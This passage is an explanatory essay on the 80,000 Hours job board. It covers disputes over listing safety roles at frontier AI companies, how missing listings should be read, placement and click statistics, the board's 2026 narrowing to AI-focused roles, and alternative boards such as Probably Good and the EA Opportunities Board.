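A commenter named Jason thought that if Miller was right that the jobs were harmful, the best argument for listing them was that a conscientious applicant might do less damage than whoever would otherwise get the job. Jason thought a board relying on this argument would have to be very clear with applicants about it, and doubted that a public board could be. Jason argued that someone who considers prison work deplorable would lack integrity if they advertised prison guard jobs as handpicked careers for tackling social injustice.

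Barnes said that 80,000 Hours would not list a role it thought was net harmful in the hope that the applicant would do less harm than someone else, because that was "too morally fraught to propose to a stranger". It also would not list a job that a person would have to do badly to have a positive impact. It might list a job in which the average new employee would make the world worse but a user of the board, because of their background in EA, would make it better, though Barnes could not immediately think of an example. Any such listing would face Cale's objection that many users find the board through search engines and have no background in EA.

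Other commenters still defended the listings, arguing that someone would fill the jobs anyway. One of them, JackM, preferred that it be someone worried about the risks. The same argument had come up under Arnold's post. Arnold replied, as 80,000 Hours did in its revised article, that the runner-up would probably do the harmful work less well. Arnold added that OpenAI was good at moving capable people into such work, and expected the net effect of one more recruit to be slightly harmful, though close to neutral. Arnold's opponent answered that influencing OpenAI might be very difficult but was still worth trying because success could matter so much.

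Halberstadt's *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (November 2026) applied the argument to alignment jobs at frontier companies. Halberstadt expected that if a concerned engineer turned one down, an equally good engineer who did not care about existential risk would take it, and the company would not slow down at all. But if the replacement is equally good, hiring the concerned engineer doesn't add much ordinary alignment work either, so the benefit has to come from what that engineer would do differently. Halberstadt suggested that they could choose research that might work on much more capable systems, influence decisions from inside, and resign publicly if the company crossed a line they had announced in advance.

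Miller made a more basic objection, that nobody had given a principled argument that people could ever reliably align AI far more intelligent than themselves. If alignment is impossible, safety research at these companies only creates false confidence and encourages them to continue. JackM thought that alignment was possible and that current AI could help to oversee its successors. A job board's editors cannot resolve this disagreement by reading vacancies more carefully. An editor who shared Miller's view would have to remove every safety research role at these companies, however genuine.

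### Company listings in 2026

80,000 Hours has kept the rule that Barnes defended. In the June 2026 version of its FAQ, it writes that a listing "means we endorse the role, not the organisation", and implies nothing about the employer's other roles or overall mission. Elsewhere in the FAQ, it describes the endorsement more modestly, as a judgment that the job may be among the best opportunities for some readers.

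80,000 Hours' descriptions of the companies have become much harsher. In March 2026 it said it did "not recommend almost any roles" at OpenAI, citing concerns about the company's safety record. It kept the safety and security listings because OpenAI might create AGI within a decade, which could make that work extremely important. By November it was warning, in *Anthropic*, that the frontier companies were "gambling with our future" by racing towards recursive self-improvement. It told readers to take a safety role at one of them only if they had a confident case for its impact compared with their other options and had discussed it with others.

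One critic in the 2024 discussion had expected 80,000 Hours to leave the OpenAI jobs up and change the disclaimer only slightly. 80,000 Hours did leave the jobs up, but the current wording is much closer to Habryka's draft than to the neutral card of July 2024, and the warning about Anthropic goes well beyond what Arnold had asked for. 80,000 Hours now also asks applicants to have a considered plan, which was Arnold's condition for working at OpenAI.

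The number of listings has not fallen in the same way. Ellen counted 33 Anthropic jobs on the board in July 2024. A November 2026 copy of 80,000 Hours' directory of organisations showed 39 at Anthropic and 28 each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The next largest count shown was 17, at FAR AI. The companies have been growing, so these figures don't show whether the editors have become more or less selective, but readers who browse the directory will see more openings at the companies it warns about than anywhere else.

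The directory marks all three companies "AI safety, policy & security roles only". This label is broader than the rule Barnes described for OpenAI in 2024, which covered only security and direct safety work. 80,000 Hours uses the same label in its profiles of OpenAI and Anthropic, but says there that it is confident only in recommending roles on safety and security issues.

AISafety.com's *Jobs* page, which probably drew on the 80,000 Hours board, gives an idea of what the label covered in early 2026. Many roles were easy to classify. OpenAI wanted researchers on biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks, and someone to lead its work detecting and responding to security incidents. Anthropic was hiring a corporate security engineer and someone to manage the disclosure of software vulnerabilities. Google DeepMind advertised for a research scientist in "Post-AGI Research", a title that doesn't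 indicate how much of the work concerns safety.

Anthropic's National Security Policy Lead is harder to classify. The post, based in San Francisco or Washington, required at least ten years' experience. The person hired might help officials prepare for stolen models or AI-assisted weapons, or help the company win contracts and favourable rules, and could easily do both at once. 80,000 Hours thinks governance staff at AI companies often do useful work, but acknowledges that these staff have a conflict of interest because they help to shape the rules for their own employer. While a security engineer can protect a model without supporting the company's plans, a policy lead's role is especially difficult to separate from the organisation because the job is to represent the company to the government.

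Readers can also miss the warnings when they find the same kinds of jobs on other sites. AISafety.com's entries give basic details such as the title, location and experience required, but don't describe the employer. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board applied the tag "Direct high impact on an important cause" to OpenAI's recursive self-improvement safety role and to the Preparedness forecasting job, which paid $325,000.

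## Whether the boards narrow the search

Apart from the disputes over its OpenAI and Anthropic listings, the 80,000 Hours board raises a worry about the jobs it leaves out. Editors with little time are likely to find most of their vacancies at organisations they already know, and readers may take a job's absence from the board as a sign that it isn't worth applying for. If both happen, applicants concentrate on a few familiar employers and give too little attention to good jobs elsewhere.

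Arden Koehler raised an early version of this worry a few months before joining the staff of 80,000 Hours, when many people in the EA community were complaining about how hard it was to get a job at an EA organisation. In *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours’ research that might help with job-search frustrations*, Koehler (2019) thought that 80,000 Hours might have contributed to the problem. Its small team had started from what the EA community knew best and worked outwards, so it rarely missed a vacancy at an EA organisation but never heard of many great jobs elsewhere. Even when staff did hear of one, they might not have time to look into it. The board was therefore more likely to list a job at an EA organisation than one with greater potential impact at an unfamiliar employer.

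Koehler also thought people tended to imagine one big list of careers, ranked from most to least impactful. Koehler rejected this picture, partly because the value of one person's work often depends on what others do, and partly because most careers on such a list would be closed to any given reader. Koehler advised readers to use 80,000 Hours to work out which options were on their own list. A job board can easily encourage readers to rely on a single shared list instead, since it looks like a list of the best jobs and its editors rate the entries.

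### What a missing job means

80,000 Hours largely accepts the first part of the worry. In its FAQ, it says the board may under-represent jobs in problem areas it knows less well, at new organisations it hasn't heard of, at large employers with too many vacancies to review, and outside the US and UK. It also has more trouble finding and checking vacancies in languages other than English. It answers the second part with the rule that a listing is a positive signal about a job and the absence of one is neutral.

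A role's absence from a board is weak evidence against it when the editors review few of that employer's vacancies. Suppose, for illustration, that they list 80% of the good roles they review and 2% of the poor ones. If they review 10% of an employer's vacancies, 92% of its good roles will be missing from the board, along with nearly all the poor ones, so readers can infer almost nothing from a role's absence. If they review 90%, only 28% of the good roles will be missing, compared with 98% of the poor ones, so absence is clearly a bad sign.

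Staff regularly check the job pages of organisations on their list, which suggests that they review most vacancies there, but they can't keep up with the largest employers. Readers can't easily tell which employers' pages staff check thoroughly. The rule would be much easier to apply if the boards published the list of pages they check and how thoroughly they check each one.

Some readers treat the 80,000 Hours board as complete. In the talk *How to have an impact when the job market is not cooperating* (LGlez, 2025), given at two EA Global conferences that year, 80,000 Hours careers adviser Laura González Salmerón called it a common misconception that all impactful jobs are on the board. Advisers mostly hear from people who want help, so this doesn't tell us how many of the board's users make the mistake. The forum post *Are there enough opportunities for AI safety specialists?* relied on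 the board in a related way, estimating the demand for operations staff in AI safety by counting its listings. The count was careful, noting that nine listings were general applications with no apparent vacancy and eight were really information security jobs, but it left out jobs that weren't on the board.

Many jobs could never appear in such a count because employers don't advertise them. In a forum comment, Barnes estimated, from impression rather than data, that more than 80% of senior hires and about 20% of junior hires in the EA movement happen without a public posting. LGlez said hiring managers often choose from a few candidates whom people in their network have recommended. Most of LGlez's recent job offers were for roles that LGlez had known about but hadn't planned to apply for until the hiring manager got in touch.

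Whether a board narrows someone's search depends on how they would otherwise find jobs. Someone with contacts in the field may see a narrower range of jobs on the board than through those contacts. For someone without them, a public list probably widens the search, even if its editors favour employers they know.

### Clicks, placements and employers' opinions

80,000 Hours reported in *Open position*, its 2022 advert for someone to run the board, that the board had more than 180,000 users in 2021. It also described the board as the second most common way into its website, after the homepage. The vacancy and click figures below come from its review of 2023 to mid-2025, and the last column is calculated from them.

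| Year | Vacancies | Clicks on vacancies | Clicks per vacancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,820 | 146,532 | 81 |
| 2021 | 3,212 | 221,906 | 69 |
| 2022 | 4,317 | 431,602 | 100 |
| 2023 | 5,210 | 781,381 | 150 |
| 2024 | 5,498 | 961,519 | 175 |

Between 2020 and 2024 the number of vacancies tripled, but clicks rose more than sixfold, so clicks per vacancy more than doubled. This is consistent with more people competing for each job but doesn't prove it, since a click isn't an application and a few famous employers may have received most of the clicks.

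By mid-2025, 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found a position through the board in 2024. This count includes volunteer projects and grants as well as jobs. There was one known placement for every 39 vacancies, or every 6,800 clicks. 80,000 Hours expected the true number to be up to three times as high, because news of placements arrives late and many people never report them. The upper limit would be 426 placements, or one for every 13 vacancies or 2,300 clicks.

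A placement also doesn't mean that the board led to the hire, since the person might have found the vacancy elsewhere. 80,000 Hours uses a stricter test for its headhunting service, which sends employers lists of possible candidates. In the first half of 2025 it counted 15 hires from these lists of people whom the employer wasn't otherwise considering and who hadn't applied by another route. The equivalent figure for the board would be lower than its placement count, perhaps much lower for jobs at well-known organisations.

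Employers listed on the board seem fairly pleased with it. In its update for the second half of 2025, 80,000 Hours described a survey of 91 organisations, from which it learned of about 181 new placements. Only 45 organisations gave usable answers about their candidates, and people who came through the board made up about 20.8% of their top candidates. The median satisfaction score was 8 out of 10, as in 2024, although employers were receiving more weak applications from the board than before.

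These results suggest that the board brings in a substantial minority of the strongest candidates at the employers that answered. Half of the organisations gave no usable answer, and those that track their applicants carefully may differ from the rest. The rise in weak applications could reflect crowding or a larger, less specialised audience. Barnes has suggested that many applicants with great credentials lack the skills and knowledge that employers want. He added that organisations may lack the managers to take on more people even when the problem needs them. One commenter compared this to a restaurant advertising across the city when it can serve only fifty customers.

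These employers' ratings don't show which jobs 80,000 Hours misses. An employer can rate the board as a source of applicants only if the board has sent it some, so a survey like this leaves out organisations the editors have never found. 80,000 Hours has also published a breakdown of placements by employer for 2018 to 2024, which has the same limitation because every placement began with a listing.

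The headhunting team has a better measure of whom it misses. In an August 2026 recruitment notice, 80,000 Hours reported that about half the people hired for roles the team had searched for were never in its database. Job board staff could run a similar test by asking people doing important AI safety work how they got their current jobs, then checking how many of those jobs were advertised but never appeared on the board. They would need to find those people without relying on 80,000 Hours' own contacts.

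### Which employers the editors find

Some evidence comes from the kinds of employer on the 80,000 Hours job board. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (80,000 Hours, March 2025) found an average of 63 AI-related postings a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, when they made up about 23% of all vacancies on the board. Nonprofits posted the most over the period, although companies and governments both briefly overtook them in early 2024.

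80,000 Hours offered two explanations for why nonprofits dominate its board. The first was its "vantage point". As a nonprofit that works closely with other nonprofits, it may find and assess their jobs more easily than jobs elsewhere. The second was that it chose to focus on AI risk partly because markets and governments might not respond strongly enough, in which case nonprofits may really offer more of the best jobs. Either explanation would produce the same pattern, so the counts don't show which is right. Reviewers could test this more fairly by applying their usual criteria to a random sample of company and government vacancies that they would not normally see.

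The analysis has a similar problem with seniority. Most of the AI-related postings were for people with one to nine years' experience, but employers often told 80,000 Hours that they would love to hire people with much more. The organisation suspected that employers seldom advertised these more senior jobs.

Barnes has urged job seekers not to treat EA jobs as the only way to have an impact, because "almost all impactful roles are not at EA orgs". The board reflects this to some extent, since frontier AI companies have the most openings in its directory and it also lists government jobs. Koehler's 2019 description of a team that mostly notices EA organisations therefore fits the AI listings less well today. But few people interested in AI need a curated board to find openings at Google DeepMind. The board's coverage of small or new employers matters more to this dispute, and 80,000 Hours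 thinks that coverage may be weak.

### The narrower focus since 2025

80,000 Hours has also deliberately narrowed the board's priorities. When it shifted its main focus to AGI in early 2025, it planned to draw more attention to the board's AI roles. Staff redesigned the page of recommended organisations, which had highlighted the top employers in each problem area, to focus on those that could help AGI go well. They kept adding roles in global health, climate change and animal welfare but spent less time looking for them. 80,000 Hours said it would rely more on outside evaluators in those areas and "might miss less established orgs or roles".

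Barnes said he sympathised with friends and organisations that felt left behind. In reply, Manuel Allgaier suggested that the board link to alternatives, or that someone combine several boards into one covering every cause.

In July 2026 Barnes went further and stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in those three areas. 80,000 Hours explained the decision by citing a series of models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex, whose abilities had grown faster than Barnes expected. He now thought transformative AI was quite likely by 2040, and perhaps much sooner. With so little time to prepare, he thought the transition was relatively unlikely to go well by default. If AI progress plateaued, the world would change less and jobs in other areas would become relatively more important, but he considered a plateau very unlikely.

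In answering objections, Barnes accepted that work on global health, animal welfare and climate change remains much more tractable, meaning that extra effort more reliably produces results. He thought the greater urgency and importance of AI outweighed this. The announcement contains no estimate of either advantage, so a reader who is less confident about the timing of transformative AI could accept all his other premises and reach the opposite conclusion.

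Another objection was that some people will do more good outside AI because other work suits them better. Barnes replied that a person's fit for a type of role usually doesn't depend on the cause, since every area needs people in operations, strategy and communications. This is hard to reconcile with his own explanation that well-qualified applicants struggle because many roles require a lot of background knowledge of EA or AI safety. LGlez also said that employers struggle to find people with both relevant experience and knowledge of the field. A senior manager at a malaria charity has the experience but may lack the knowledge. Good managers are among the people these employers find hardest to hire, so moving to AI safety could still be worthwhile, but it would probably take longer than Barnes implied.

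The change might also shrink the board's audience. Barnes considered this an acceptable risk and pointed out that most users were already focused on AI roles. Since the 2025 shift, about 88% had clicked only or mostly on roles relevant to transformative AI, 4% on a balance of roles, and 8% only or mostly on others. These figures suggest that few current users will lose the listings they use. They are weaker evidence of what people originally wanted, because the board had been giving AI roles more prominence throughout that period and people looking for other work may have left. The 8% could also be a lot of people, about 14,000 if the board still had only the 180,000 users it had in 2021.

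Barnes acknowledged that reasonable people could consider other causes just as important, and that he could be wrong. He promised to explain more clearly on the board why it still lists junior roles in the three areas, but a month later Cale complained that the explanation was hard to find. The rule about missing jobs also needs an exception. If a senior malaria job is now missing, that is probably because 80,000 Hours has decided not to recommend such jobs, and a reader who disagrees with that decision should ignore the absence.

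### Other boards

For people who want those jobs, 80,000 Hours now links more prominently to Animal Advocacy Careers, the EA Opportunities Board and Probably Good. It has coordinated with all three so they can support the employers it no longer lists.

Probably Good has tried most directly to counter the narrowing. It announced in *We're scaling our job board to help people find impactful roles* that it had roughly tripled its list to more than 800 roles, with particular attention to causes, regions and organisations it thought EA neglected. After relaunching the board, it reported more than fivefold growth over the previous year and well over 100,000 clicks in *Launching a massively improved version of our job board* (2026). By late May the board had more than 1,600 roles (*Probably Good's Quick takes*, 2026). Its audience is still much smaller than that of 80,000 Hours, which recorded almost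 a million clicks in 2024.

The EA Opportunities Board is close to the combined board that Allgaier suggested. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs it, added full-time roles in April 2026. Hasselblad (2026), in *The EA Opportunities Board now has full-time roles*, reported that monthly visitors had grown from about 1,500 at the start of 2025 to 7,900. About 48% of visitors were not using other popular boards to find EA roles. These visitors may search only this board, but its full-time listings include most of those from 80,000 Hours and most of the roles that Probably Good highlights.

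An organiser of an EA group in Cambridge asked in the comments why anyone should recommend the other boards as well. Probably Good replied that it highlights only about a fifth of its roles, the ones whose impact it is more confident about. The rest may suit some people better, given their skills and how much difference they would make in each job. Barnes recommended the 80,000 Hours board to people who expect transformative AI in the coming years and the others to people who are less sure.

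Visiting several AI safety job boards may add little when they share the 80,000 Hours listings. A separate search by other editors is more useful, and comparing the results could give a rough idea of how many jobs both have missed. Suppose 80,000 Hours found 100 suitable jobs, Probably Good found 60, and 30 were on both lists. Since 80,000 Hours found half of the jobs on Probably Good's list, this suggests it found about half of all suitable jobs, or 100 out of 200. The two boards together would list 130, leaving about 70 that neither had found. The estimate assumes that the editors search independently. If they share listings or follow the same organisations, the overlap will be larger and the estimate of missing jobs will be too low.

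A board can also reach more employers by selecting jobs less strictly. In May 2026, AI Safety Careers' *AI Safety Jobs* page had 237 active roles. They included a doctoral position at the University of Stuttgart and research posts in Tübingen, the kind of opportunity outside the US and UK that 80,000 Hours thinks it may miss. But the page also listed an engineering job at xAI, a frontier AI company, on infrastructure for reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding good results. According to the page's summary, the work involved evaluating models and "improving their performance". By that description, it is a capabilities role, which 80,000 Hours aims to exclude. The page also listed a job at the engineering company Bosch on the safety of self-driving cars. Experienced researchers can quickly skip such entries and benefit from the longer list, but newcomers may not recognise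 them and could apply to xAI believing the job is AI safety work.
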